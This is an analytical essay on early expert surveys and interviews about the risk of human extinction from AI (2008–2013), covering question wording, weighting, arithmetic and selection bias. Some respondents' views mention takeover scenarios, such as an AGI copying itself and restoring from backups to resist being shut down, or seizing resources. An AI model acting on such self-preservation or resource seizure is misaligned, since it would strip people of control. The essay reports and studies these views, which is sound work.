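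Sandberg and Bostrom found no statistically significant difference in the outcomes expected by philosophers, AI and robotics researchers, other computer scientists, and the remaining respondents. But there were only six philosophers and eight people in each of the two computing groups, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The poll also asked who would build the first human-level AI. Respondents mostly named industry, academia and the military, and generally gave open-source projects a smaller chance. Those who gave open source a larger chance tended to give more probability to an extremely good outcome, with a correlation of 0.64. Sandberg and Bostrom had compared roughly 120 pairs of answers, about six of which would have looked significant by chance, but this correlation remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. It doesn't show that these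 respondents thought open-source development was safer. They may have been optimistic about both open collaboration and AI, and the form, unlike the one at AGI-09, did not ask for a separate estimate for each developer.

Of the 35 respondents, 30 put the chance that human-level AI would ever be built at 90% or more, as long as no global catastrophe halted progress. Three put it between 50% and 90%, and two implied that it was impossible. If one of the 30 gave existential catastrophe a 20% chance assuming that AI is built, dropping the assumption would lower the estimate only to about 18% (0.9 × 20%). Adding a deadline would lower it further, because the median date by which respondents were 90% confident of human-level AI was 2150. The report does not state whether the two who implied it was impossible answered the question about its consequences, or how they did so.

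Sandberg and Bostrom described the exercise as an informal poll of a self-selected group and recommended taking the results with "a large grain of salt". They also noted that some participants had come in groups whose members presumably held similar views. Six forms from colleagues who had discussed the subject for years, for example, would provide less evidence than six independent opinions.

### AGI-11: true or false

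The third poll had only two questions, which James Barrat, a documentary film-maker, and Ben Goertzel emailed to participants after the AGI-11 conference in August 2011. According to *AGI-11 survey*, Mills's summary for AI Impacts, 60 of the more than 200 people registered replied. The first question was about when AGI would arrive. For the second, respondents marked as true or false the statement that AGI "(however I define it) will be a net positive event for humankind". About 85% marked it true.

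The remaining people, about 15% or nine in all, marked it false. That 15% is a share of people, not an estimate of the chance that AI would do more harm than good, since nobody at AGI-11 gave a probability. If all 60 had thought there was a 30% chance of a harmful outcome, each would have considered a good outcome more likely and marked "true", and the share answering "false" would have been 0%.

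The actual result puts only loose limits on what respondents believed. Assume that people marked "true" if they thought the chance of net harm was below 50%, and "false" if they thought it was above. The average is lowest if the 51 who marked "true" saw no risk at all and the nine others were barely over the line:

(51 × 0% + 9 × 50%) ÷ 60 = 7.5%

It is highest if the 51 were just under the line and the nine were certain of harm:

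(51 × 50% + 9 × 100%) ÷ 60 = 57.5%

Any average between those two figures is consistent with the poll. The average would be guaranteed to equal 15% only if all 60 respondents were completely certain, with 51 giving harm a probability of 0% and nine giving it 100%. Few people can have been that confident about a technology that did not exist.

Even these limits depend on how respondents understood "net positive". Some may have weighed the size of the possible gains and losses as well as their chances. Someone who saw a 90% chance of great prosperity and a 10% chance of extinction could reasonably mark the statement false because they thought no prosperity was worth the risk, while someone else with the same probabilities could mark it true.

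Some of the nine who marked "false" may also have believed that AGI would never arrive, an answer the first question allowed. Somebody who believed that could hardly agree that AGI "will be" a positive event. Nearly 90% expected AGI before 2100, so at most a handful chose "never", but even a few people would be a large share of nine. Mills notes that many respondents complained in their comments about the survey's structure and suggested more or different answer options.

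The result can still be compared with the one from AGI-09, where four of 21 people (19%) thought a strongly negative outcome more than 60% likely in all three cases. Those four would presumably have marked the AGI-11 statement false. Others nearer to 50%, or pessimistic about only one developer, might have done the same, so 19% is a minimum for the share who would have rejected it. Given such small numbers, this is close to the 15% at AGI-11 two years later. Firm pessimists seem to have been a minority at both conferences, but this gives little indication of how much risk the majority saw.

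The Winter Intelligence answers suggest that people who marked the AGI-11 statement true could still have seen a large risk of an extremely bad outcome. Someone who gave the five outcomes, from best to worst, probabilities of 40%, 15%, 10%, 5% and 30% would put the chance of a good result at 55%, so they could honestly have marked the statement true despite the 30% chance of an extremely bad one.

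A much later survey confirms that many people take both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes seriously. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They found that 68.3% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. That is about a third of everyone who answered (0.683 × 0.48 ≈ 0.33). Similarly, 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. The 5% threshold is lower than the "strong weight" that Sandberg and Bostrom described, so these results do not show that people consider the two extremes equally likely.

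## The same question put to four groups: the Müller and Bostrom poll of 2012–2013

The Winter Intelligence poll of 2011 had 35 respondents, all from one conference. Between November 2012 and May 2013, Vincent Müller, a philosopher who organised conferences on the theory of AI, and Nick Bostrom put nearly the same question about outcomes to four groups and received 170 answers. On average, respondents gave an 18% chance to the outcome labelled "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Group averages ranged from 6% to 24%, so the overall figure depends heavily on how many people replied from each group.

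### The questionnaire

Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people by email. Those who did not respond got reminders after ten and twenty days. The web form accepted answers only through unique links in the invitations, so that uninvited people could not take part. One group, a Greek professional association, received the request and reminders through its mailing list because the organisers could not obtain individual addresses, so they could not tell which of its members had answered.

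Müller and Bostrom kept the questionnaire to one web page to encourage replies. It had four main questions, three more about the respondent, and a box for comments. The first main question listed research approaches, such as neural networks and cognitive science, and asked which might contribute most to building a highly capable machine. Müller and Bostrom put it first so that respondents would think about what the work would involve before estimating when it would succeed. The other three main questions asked when such a machine would exist, how likely it was that superintelligence would soon follow, and how probable each of five outcomes for humanity was.

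The form used the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Müller and Bostrom coined it because they expected "human-level intelligence" to provoke resistance. They also thought that established terms such as "singularity" or "artificial general intelligence" would associate the poll with particular groups or opinions. Because the definition described the work a machine could do, it also avoided the need to agree on what intelligence is.

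The invitation was less neutral than the term, because the letter to the most-cited AI researchers stated that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Even a recipient who had never heard of Müller or Bostrom could see from the title that Bostrom was writing about the technology's dangers.

The definition was also ambiguous. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they perhaps should have explained whether "most" meant most kinds of profession or the professions that most people work in. In the comments collected in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, one respondent asked whether a system programmed for a single profession would qualify, and thought that if so, the target might already have been reached, depending on how finely human work was divided. Another pointed out that a bundle of specialised programs for medical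 diagnosis, legal work and so on might meet the definition without being generally intelligent. Respondents who pictured such programs would have less reason to fear a catastrophe than those who pictured a single system with its own goals, even if both groups agreed on how dangerous each kind of system was.

### The four groups

The table shows when each group received the questionnaire and how many of its members answered.

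| Group | Asked in | Answers | Response rate | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | November 2012 | 43 of 88 | 49% | 25% |
| AGI: participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence | December 2012 | 72 of 111 | 65% | 42% |
| EETN: members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | April 2013 | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 15% |
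| TOP100: the 100 most-cited living authors in AI | May 2013 | 29 of 100 | 29% | 17% |
| All | | 170 of 549 | 31% | 100% |

Müller had organised the PT-AI conference in Thessaloniki in October 2011, more than a year before the poll. Its participants were mostly interested in theory, and many were critical of claims that AI would progress easily. The AGI group had met in Oxford in December 2012 for AGI-12 and a companion conference on the impacts and risks of general AI, and received the questionnaire about ten days later. Müller and Bostrom had organised the companion conference and hosted AGI-12, so these respondents knew who was running the poll.

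The two remaining groups had no such connection. EETN admits only published AI researchers. For TOP100, the organisers took a citation ranking from Microsoft Academic Search, removed researchers who had died and added others to bring the total back to a hundred. The people in this group were senior and older than the average academic, and many were in the United States.

Of the 170 answers, 107 came from people whose main discipline was computer science and 20 from philosophers. Müller and Bostrom sent the form only once to people who belonged to more than one group but counted their reply in each group, so the total includes some people more than once. Respondents rated their expertise on the poll's questions at 5.85 on average, and their expertise in technical AI work at 6.26, on a scale from 0 to 9.

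Some of those invited objected to the poll itself, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who refused to take part. The organisers later pressed a small sample of non-respondents for answers.

### Dates, and the step to superintelligence

The second question asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, assuming that scientific work continued without major disruption. The medians were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Respondents could also tick "never", and 28 did so for the 90% chance. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of the averages. Counting "never" as later than any date would probably have moved the 90% median beyond 2075.

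At the 50% mark the groups were at most ten years apart, with 2040 for AGI, 2048 for PT-AI and 2050 for the other two. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, citing Bostrom's book, lists the TOP100 medians as 2022, 2040 and 2075, but the paper gives 2024, 2050 and 2070. The AI Impacts dates match those for all respondents combined, so someone probably copied the wrong row.

For the third question, respondents assumed that HLMI existed and estimated the probability that a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty years. The median estimates were 10% and 75%. The groups differed much more this time. The thirty-year median was 90% for AGI, 60% for PT-AI, 55% for EETN and 50% for TOP100.

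### The five outcomes

For the last main question, respondents estimated how positive or negative the overall impact on humanity would be "in the long run", again assuming that HLMI would at some point exist. They had to divide 100% among the five outcomes. The table shows the average probability for each.

| Outcome | PT-AI | AGI | EETN | TOP100 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) | 18% | 24% | 6% | 8% | 18% |
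| On balance bad | 17% | 12% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| More or less neutral | 23% | 12% | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| On balance good | 24% | 25% | 30% | 40% | 28% |
| Extremely good | 17% | 28% | 31% | 20% | 24% |

Like the Winter Intelligence results, the 18% for all respondents is a conditional estimate with no deadline. Müller and Bostrom put the question even to people who doubted that HLMI was possible. About 30 respondents had ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim" in reply to the first question. One respondent, Tom Ziemke, thought it odd to force non-believers to assume that HLMI would exist, and asked whether this would make their answers very difficult to interpret.

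Every group gave the two good outcomes more probability than the two bad ones. The margin was narrow in PT-AI (41% to 35%) and wide in TOP100 (60% to 21%). The AGI group gave catastrophe the highest probability but was not the most pessimistic overall, since it gave the good outcomes 53%, more than PT-AI did. It also put over half of its probability on the two most extreme outcomes. The people at Winter Intelligence had answered in much the same way.

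The gap between 24% and 8% may partly reflect AGI participants' view that superintelligence was more likely to follow, but this cannot explain the whole pattern. The PT-AI and EETN groups gave nearly the same median probability of superintelligence within thirty years (60% and 55%), yet PT-AI gave catastrophe three times the probability that EETN did. The two groups must have differed on how dangerous such machines would be, or on how soon any danger would be under control, but the form had no question about either.

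All the figures in the outcome table are means, whereas the poll's headline figures for dates and superintelligence are medians, so a few high answers may have raised them. The 8% for TOP100, for example, could come from 26 people who answered 3% and three who answered 50%:

(26 × 3% + 3 × 50%) ÷ 29 ≈ 8%

The median in that case would be 3%. Müller and Bostrom did not publish medians for the outcomes, but on the question about superintelligence within two years the median was 10% and the mean 19%, which gives some idea of how far the two could differ. In groups this small, one person can also shift the average noticeably. A single member of EETN who was certain of catastrophe would have contributed nearly four of that group's six percentage points, so we can't conclude anything from the difference between 6% and 8%.

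The 18% is the average probability respondents gave for a catastrophe, not the share of experts who expect one. The computer security company Sophos confused the two in the title of its article *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an existential threat* (2015). The average would be 18% if all 170 respondents had answered 18%, in which case none would have thought catastrophe likely, or if about 31 had been certain of catastrophe and the rest had ruled it out.

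### The same answers, weighted differently

The AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 answers, or 42%, and gave the highest probability of catastrophe. Its weight in the total was an accident of conference attendance and willingness to reply. If half as many AGI participants had answered, with the same average estimate, the overall figure would have been about 15%.

The next table combines the printed group averages in several ways.

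| Weighting | Extremely bad | Bad or extremely bad |
|---|---|---|
| PT-AI and AGI only, by number of answers | 22% | 36% |
| All four groups, by number of answers | 17% | 31% |
| All four groups, equal weight for each | 14% | 28% |
| All four groups, by number of people invited | 12% | 25% |
| EETN and TOP100 only, by number of answers | 7% | 20% |

None of these is the correct average, because the four groups together do not make up any population. Weighting by the number invited estimates what the overall mean would have been if non-respondents had agreed with the respondents in their group. But it gives Greek researchers nearly half of the total weight, which makes it unsuitable for measuring world opinion. Equal weighting is just as arbitrary, since the result would change if the organisers had polled a fifth group. The last row shows the view of established AI researchers, but it rests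 on only 55 answers.

Müller and Bostrom contrast "theoretical" groups (PT-AI and AGI) with "technical" groups (EETN and TOP100). SSC Podcast (2021), an audio version of a blog post about a later survey, divides the respondents similarly, reporting figures of around 20% for people in the philosophy of AI and "other very speculative fields" and around 7% for people in normal technical research. The figures are about right, but the labels are misleading, because Müller and Bostrom write that the vast majority of the AGI participants did technical work. The AGI group differed in its commitment to building general intelligence, which most AI research at the time did not attempt. In the question about research approaches, 46% of AGI respondents named whole brain emulation, the copying of a particular brain in software, while nobody in TOP100 did. The disagreement about catastrophe may therefore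 have more to do with which kind of AI people took seriously than with whether their work was technical or philosophical.

### Seventeen or eighteen per cent

Weighting each group's average by its number of answers should reproduce the overall figure of 18%. It does not:

(43 × 18% + 72 × 24% + 26 × 6% + 29 × 8%) ÷ 170 = 17.0%

Rounding cannot explain the difference. Even if every group's true average were almost half a point higher than the printed one, the total would be just under 17.5% and still round to 17%.

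The double counting could explain the discrepancy. If Müller and Bostrom counted people with two memberships once in the overall column but twice in the group columns, the two calculations would cover slightly different sets of answers. Based on the printed figures, raising the total to 17.5% would take at least five such people, all giving catastrophe no chance. Skipped questions might have had a similar effect. Nearly all the published percentages for the first question fit 169 respondents rather than 170, so at least one person seems to have left something blank.

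Another clue is that the poll's original results page on the PT-AI website gives different overall averages. From best outcome to worst, they are 26%, 30%, 20%, 15% and 19%, which total 110%. If every answer totals 100%, the averages must too, unless empty boxes are treated as missing instead of as zero. Suppose one person puts 100% on "extremely good" and leaves the other boxes empty, and another puts 50% on the best outcome and 50% on the worst. Averaging only the filled boxes gives 75% for the best outcome and 50% for the worst, a total of 125%. Some people may also have submitted answers that did not total 100%. The form displayed a wrong total in red, but Müller and Bostrom do not say that it rejected such answers.

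The paper's figures do add up to 100%, so someone must have corrected the calculation before publication. Scaling the results page's figures down to total 100% gives 14% and 17% for the last two outcomes. The weighted group averages, 13.6% and 17.0%, round to the same figures, but the paper has 13% and 18%. These two rough methods suggest that one percentage point ended up in the wrong row, although neither proves it.

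The individual answers would settle the matter. Müller and Bostrom promised to put the raw data online, but the page they gave, PT-AI's *ai polls*, now only refers visitors to the published chapter. The discrepancy is small compared with the effect of the weighting, and it disappears when the two bad outcomes are combined. The combined figure is 31% in the paper and 30.6% when calculated from the groups.

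### Objections from respondents

Many of the comments were about the difficulty of asking good questions, and several bear directly on the answers about outcomes. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, complained that the last question did not address the problem of "compared to what". Suppose that humanity would face a 30% risk of catastrophe from war, disease and other causes without HLMI, and that HLMI would add a danger of its own but reduce the total to 20%. One respondent might put 20% on "extremely bad" because that is the total risk with HLMI, while another might put 0% because HLMI had made the future safer. Some of those polled took that possibility seriously. Stephen Muggleton wrote that the long-term challenges to humanity's existence "require all the intelligence we can engineer".

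Sutton also objected to the assumption of a single impact on humanity, since people disagree about what is good and bad. David Davenport, for example, thought it likely that superior machines would replace humanity, which he called "probably a good thing" and compared to the step from Neanderthals to modern humans. Someone with that opinion could expect human extinction and still assign most of the probability to the good outcomes.

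Bill Hibbard, by contrast, thought the main problem was that AI would enable a small group of people to dominate everyone else, not that it would wipe out humanity. If such a group could never lose power, its rule might well count as an existential catastrophe, even if nobody died. The form did not define "existential catastrophe", so respondents had to decide for themselves what it meant. The 18% could therefore be too high as an estimate of the chance of extinction, because it includes disasters that people would survive, or too low, because some respondents may have regarded extinction as acceptable.

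Some respondents doubted that anyone could answer such questions. Rolf Pfeifer found it "extremely hard to provide informed answers that go beyond mere guessing". An anonymous respondent would have preferred words such as "high" and "very high" to a choice between 90% and 97%, but verbal answers cannot be averaged, which was also a problem with Michie's 1972 poll.

### From "one in three" to a case for research

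According to the paper's abstract, experts put the chance of this development being "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three. That figure is the sum of the mean probabilities for "on balance bad" (13%) and "extremely bad" (18%), or 31%. The means can be added because the outcomes are mutually exclusive. But a reader who sees only the abstract might mistake one in three for the risk of catastrophe. More than two-fifths of it is the chance of a milder result, such as HLMI making most people somewhat worse off.

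The same sentence is also slightly inaccurate about what the question covered. "This development" follows a sentence on superintelligence, and the paper discusses the results under the heading "The impact of superintelligence", but respondents had assumed only that HLMI would exist. The typical TOP100 respondent gave an even chance that superintelligence would not arrive within thirty years of HLMI, so part of the probability refers to a world without superintelligence, at least for some decades.

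Müller and Bostrom had noticed that some people were very concerned about superintelligent AI while others ignored it or regarded it as science fiction. They wanted to find out how opinion was distributed, and hoped to see how it changed over time. They stressed that the poll aimed to "gauge the perception" of people in the field, not to obtain well-founded predictions, and recommended "some grains of salt". Müller and Bostrom (2014), in *Questionnaire*, opened a version of the form to the general public. AI Impacts later asked researchers a similar question about dates, but with a refined definition of HLMI.

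The poll shows more agreement about dates than about danger. In the abstract of a short version that appeared in 2014, Müller and Bostrom describe "an agreement among experts" that AI would probably reach human ability around 2040 to 2050. They do not claim agreement about the outcome, and the group averages for catastrophe differ by a factor of four.

Müller and Bostrom nevertheless conclude that experts' views "should be reason enough" to study the effects of superintelligence before it is too late, since experts think it will probably come within a few decades and may well be bad for humanity. The argument does not depend on the exact figure. The lowest of the four group averages was 6%, and nobody would open a bridge that engineers gave a 6% chance of collapse. But the argument does depend on research being able to reduce the danger, a question the poll did not include. It also depends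 on the respondents' opinions being some evidence of what will happen, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that the poll measured only perceptions. At most, the worry of well-informed people is a reason to examine their arguments.

Müller and Bostrom also give a more modest version of the argument, which does not depend on the survey results. They know of no compelling reason to believe that progress in AI will halt, or that superintelligent systems will be good for humanity, so they conclude that people should investigate the risks. But a technology that is not guaranteed to be good could carry a risk of 1% or 90%, so this version does not show how much research the danger deserves.

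## Extinction if AI is badly built: Alexander Kruel's interviews, 2011 to 2013

Alexander Kruel asked specifically about extinction, whereas the conference polls and the Müller and Bostrom poll covered bad outcomes in general and mostly reported group results. He published each person's answer under their name, often with their reasons. Kruel wrote as XiXiDu on LessWrong, a community blog that Eliezer Yudkowsky had started. In his standard email, he told academics that he was not a journalist, had no formal academic position, and wanted to learn how aware they were of risks from AI.

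AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* reports that Alexander Kruel interviewed 37 people, starting in 2011 and probably finishing in 2012. LessWrong's *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* gives the dates as 2011 to 2013, and the site's list of interviews has 36 names.

### What "badly done" meant

In most of his early emails, Kruel asked for the probability of "human extinction as a result of badly done AI". A note defined badly done AI as "AGI capable of self-modification that is not provably non-dangerous", meaning a generally intelligent machine that can rewrite its own program and that nobody can prove is safe.

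That wording covers almost any self-modifying AGI that anyone could build. Stan Franklin, a computer scientist in Memphis, replied that proofs occur only in mathematics. Leo Pape, a robotics researcher, added that engineers cannot prove how even simple machines will behave, and that air travel would be a lot safer if they could. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber said that attempts to ensure that all AIs are provably friendly "seem doomed", because once somebody publishes a workable design, users will give it whatever goals they like. If these three are right, the condition about proof excludes nothing, and the question is simply how likely extinction is once a self-modifying AGI exists.

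In everyday English, though, "badly done" means built carelessly. Peter Bentley of University College London seems to have understood it that way. In XiXiDu's *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*, he dismisses the idea that clever AI could be dangerous and worries only about "stupid AI", which might kill people by accident. The two readings can lead to very different numbers. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the builders will be careless, a 20% chance of extinction if they are, and a 1% chance if they are not. On the everyday reading, the answer is 20%. On Kruel's definition, it is:

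0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9%

Kruel also changed the question as he went along. The table shows five versions.

| Outcome | Condition | Time limit | Some of those who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Us being wiped out" | "Badly done AI", undefined | None | Schmidhuber, Franklin |
| "Negative" consequences, defined as extinction | "Badly done AI", undefined | None | Shane Legg |
| Human extinction | "Badly done AI", defined as above | None | Pat Hayes, Tim Finin, Brandon Rohrer |
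| Human extinction | Self-modifying AI, "not provably non-dangerous" | None | Pei Wang, Paul Cohen |
| Human extinction | Self-modifying AI, "not provably non-dangerous" | 100 years | Peter Gacs, Michael Dyer |

The first version of the question dates from June 2011, when XiXiDu (2011) posted the Schmidhuber interview. It set no time limit, so Schmidhuber could choose his own, and his whole answer was "Low for the next few months". By January 2012, Kruel had dropped the phrase "badly done" and added "if that is even possible" after the words about proof. Kruel noted that he added the 100-year limit after receiving answers from Kevin Korb of Monash University, who had complained that humanity is certain to die out eventually. Other people in the same batch, including Gacs and Dyer, may also have answered the version without a limit.

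The time limit could greatly change an answer. Donald Loveland, a retired specialist in automated theorem proving, put the probability of extinction at 95% "ultimately", because he expected artificial minds to replace humans by a kind of evolution. But he also felt that humans were safe from an AI takeover this century, so he would presumably have given a figure close to zero for the next 100 years.

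Some LessWrong readers found the questions loaded and feared they would put researchers off the subject. At one point, LessWrong's own page, *Interview series on risks from AI*, called the series "unreflective, poorly thought-out". Kruel replied in *Talk:Interview series on risks from AI* that he had twice asked the community to refine the questions and had changed them both times.

### Reasons for low estimates

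Pat Hayes, a long-standing AI researcher, answered, "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." He argued that a manufactured system would have no feelings towards people, friendly or hostile, and no ambition unless somebody built it in. He imagined a superintelligent machine as an unworldly scientist who answers questions and otherwise wants to be left alone. A reader objected that such a machine, without any hostility, might seize resources to answer a hard question, as in Bostrom's example of the mathematical problem. Hayes also thought the machine would have no means of making far-reaching changes, so his estimate depends on the machine staying confined as well as lacking ambition.

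Monica Anderson, who ran a small AI company, answered 0.00% for another reason. She argued that any intelligence must be fallible, so people could always unplug it sooner or later, especially with the help of the previous year's best AI. Laurent Orseau, an AGI researcher in the same group of interviews, said an AGI would be very hard to destroy because it could copy itself, restore itself from backups and travel at the speed of information. He still thought the risk of extinction would be low if people took the risk seriously.

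Brandon Rohrer of Sandia National Laboratories put the chance of extinction at under 1%, and Tim Finin of the University of Maryland put it at 0.1%. Neither gave a reason, and Rohrer called his answers "wild-ass guesses". Their low estimates may partly reflect doubt that a superintelligence would appear soon after human-level AI. Rohrer gave less than a 1% chance that a human-level AI would make itself vastly superhuman within five years, and Finin gave 1%.

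Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, did expect it to appear soon. He gave a 90% chance that machines would do about 80% of human jobs by 2100, and a 90% chance that such a machine would become superhuman within five years. Yet he put extinction this century at 0.01%. Even if he meant this as an overall estimate and not one conditional on AI being built, the implied risk from a superhuman machine is tiny:

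0.01% ÷ (0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.012%, or about 1 in 8,000

Nilsson did not explain why he thought superhuman machines were so safe. He may have been thinking of machines that did jobs extremely well but had little power over the world. He still took the subject seriously, calling LessWrong's goals "extremely important" and wanting work on safety to grow as AGI came closer.

Peter Gacs, a computer scientist who works on information theory, gave a probability near 1%. He thought humans might lose their place at the forefront of progress, but if they became irrelevant, machines would have little reason to eradicate them. He assumed at least some people would find ways to survive for several more centuries.

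### Reasons for higher estimates

Michael Dyer, an AI professor, agreed with Gacs that humans could lose their leading position, and he gave this "loss of dominance" a 100% probability. He believed that humans would escape extinction only if their "robot masters" decided to keep some of them, but he didn't estimate how likely that was. His answer would count as a very high risk estimate in a survey about loss of control, but in one about extinction it could fall anywhere from 0% to 100%.

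The highest near-term estimate came from Shane Legg, who had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and is now chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind. He thought humans would probably go extinct eventually, with technology likely playing a part. For the chance of extinction within a year of something like human-level AI, he answered, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He did not say he considered the two figures equally likely, but if he did, the number to use in a decision would be their average, 27.5%.

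Legg ranked AI as the number one risk for the century, ahead of an engineered disease. He thought prolonged suffering unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do it "pretty efficiently". *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, part of If Anyone Builds It's online material for a book about the danger, quotes his answer beside much more recent estimates, several of them for broader kinds of disaster. The quotation leaves out his view that extinction will probably happen eventually but keeps the one-year limit, which is easy to overlook. The limit makes his estimate narrow, because it excludes cases such as a machine killing everyone three years after it appeared.

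### Pei Wang's objection to probabilities

Pei Wang, who was trying to build a general-purpose AI, declined to give a number. He saw little sense in talking about "probability" here, "except to drop all of its mathematical meaning". He did not elaborate, but his other answers suggest a reason. He expected an AI to learn from experience, so its behaviour would depend on that experience as well as its design. If so, nobody could calculate the danger from the design alone, and there were no past cases from which to estimate it.

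Most of his answer was about the demand for proof of safety. He wrote that physics, chemistry and biology have all given people ways to cause human extinction, and asked whether scientists should pause them all until they are provably safe. He accepted that AI could lead to extinction too, but did not think this was a reason to stop, because every non-trivial action has unforeseen consequences and people who waited for proof could do nothing.

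This is a strong argument against insisting on proof, but it does not make estimates pointless. Wang wanted people to make their best decisions about AI according to the consequences they predict, which requires some idea of how likely those consequences are. A one in a million chance of extinction might be worth taking for a technology that cured most diseases, but a one in three chance would not. Someone who refuses to estimate the chance still has to decide whether to go ahead. Wang also gave 2020, 2030 and 2050 as rough dates by which he saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, respectively, of AI about as good as humans at science and engineering. Nobody had built such a machine either, so those percentages were just as subjective as an estimate of extinction risk would have been.

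Wang could reply that his own research gave him some basis for judging progress, but that a figure for extinction would look more exact than the knowledge behind it. Legg's range of 5% to 50% partly avoids this problem because it makes the uncertainty obvious. But the objection is a good reason to give little weight to the difference between Finin's 0.1% and Gacs's 1%.

### Did most of them find extinction implausible?

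Kruel's four group interviews, and his individual ones with Schmidhuber, Franklin, Legg and the doctoral student Abram Demski, cover 26 people. Nine of the 26 gave a number or a range for extinction:

- Hayes and Anderson: 0%
- Nilsson: 0.01%
- Finin and Demski: about 0.1%
- Rohrer: under 1%
- Gacs: near 1%
- Legg: 5% to 50%
- Loveland: 95%

The median estimate is about 0.1%, but it combines answers to different questions, since the periods they cover range from one year to the whole of the future. Demski's figure was originally .0001. A reader of Kruel's interview with him noticed that Demski had multiplied by an extra 0.1, so the result should have been closer to .001.

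Interviewees were more willing to give numbers for when human-level AI would arrive, and AI Impacts found that 20 of them answered that question in full. In its summary, AI Impacts says only that most respondents appeared to find extinction from human-level AI implausible. It supports this with 11 answers, which it calls an arbitrary selection. The selection omits the answers from Nilsson, Legg and Loveland, which include the two highest figures and the lowest one above zero.

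The summary is still roughly right. Counting answers in words as well as numbers, 18 of the 26 thought extinction by AI was unlikely, at least for the period they had in mind. Paul Cohen, for example, put it "near zero" from his vantage point, while John Tromp ruled it out only for his own lifetime. But four of the 18 were optimistic about a different situation from the one in the question. David Plaisted, Korb and Orseau assumed people would take precautions, and Richard Loosemore denied that anybody could build a capable AI with unstable motives. Excluding these four leaves 14 of the 26, a bare majority.

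The other eight gave mixed answers. Legg, Loveland and Dyer saw a substantial danger, at least in the long run. Eray Ozkural thought autonomous machines with selfish goals were "very dangerous" but gave no probability. Wang and Pape accepted that extinction was possible. Schmidhuber spoke only of the next few months, and Alan Bundy questioned the assumptions and did not answer directly.

### Answering by name

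Experts who answer publicly face pressures that an anonymous poll avoids. Some replied to Kruel but asked him not to publish their answers. One expert declined to give a firm opinion in public and joked that he might be more forthcoming "in private in a bar".

It is hard to say whether this raised or lowered the estimates. A researcher who depends on grants and the respect of colleagues might give a lower figure in public than in private. One LessWrong reader suspected that scientists would reassure outsiders to protect their funding. Institutions can have a similar interest. IIIM, Kristinn Thorisson's research institute in Iceland, advertised his answers to Kruel in *Experts’ Answers to Kruel’s Questions on the Risks of AI* as helping to "dispel some concerns and misconceptions" about AI. However, many of LessWrong's readers took the danger seriously. After reading their comments, one interviewee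 told Kruel, "You asked, I answered, they think I'm an idiot." Somebody who wanted these readers' approval might have given a higher figure.

Publishing the answers also let later interviewees read earlier ones. Kruel's standard email listed the people he had already interviewed, and Rohrer said he had enjoyed their responses. Bentley wrote that he agreed with Hayes. Bentley may have held that opinion already, but his answer and Hayes's are not independent.

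## Who answered and who did not

Kruel decided whom to email, and each person decided whether to reply. LessWrong's page on the series lists the people he interviewed but not those who ignored him or turned him down, so nobody can tell whether his 37 interviewees were typical of the researchers he approached. If they weren't, his results suffer from selection bias, which means that the people who answered differ from the group readers take them to represent.

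Selection can distort a survey through who joins the group or attends the conference, which of them the organisers ask, who replies, and which replies the organisers include in their calculations. Even the response rate is unknown for three of the six early surveys.

| Survey | People asked | Answers | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2008 | Participants in a conference on global catastrophes | Not reported | Unknown |
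| AGI-09, 2009 | Participants in a conference on general AI | 21 | Unknown |
| Winter Intelligence, 2011 | Participants in a conference on machine intelligence | 35 | About 41% |
| AGI-11, 2011 | People registered for a conference on general AI | 60 | Under 30% |
| Kruel, from 2011 | Individuals he chose | 37 | Unknown |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | Two conference groups, a Greek association and the most-cited AI authors | 170 | 31% |

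### Who came to the conferences

People who thought global catastrophe was far-fetched had little reason to pay to attend a conference about it, so those who filled in the 2008 form probably gave higher estimates than their colleagues at home would have. Even if this had doubled every estimate, the order of the risks would have stayed the same. The survey is therefore a better guide to how participants ranked AI against war or disease than to the size of any one risk. But the ranking would also be unreliable if the conference drew more people worried about AI than about pandemics. Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers about errors of judgement in the 2008 answers, but not about who had attended.

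Sandberg and Bostrom's report on the Winter Intelligence poll warns that the participants were "an already self-selected group". Participants chose from five options, from "not at all" to "major research focus", to describe how much they had thought about machine intelligence before the conference. Sandberg and Bostrom reported an average of 3.75 out of 5, just below the option for a minor research focus or sustained study.

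The visiting groups with presumably similar views need not have pushed the poll's average up or down, but they made it less reliable. Statisticians estimate the loss with a formula in which n is the number of answers, m the size of each group, and r the correlation between the opinions of people in the same group:

Effective number of answers = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If all 35 people had come in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between answers within a group, the poll would have given about as much information as 12 independent answers (35 ÷ 3). Sandberg and Bostrom do not give the sizes of the groups, so the actual loss of information could have been much smaller.

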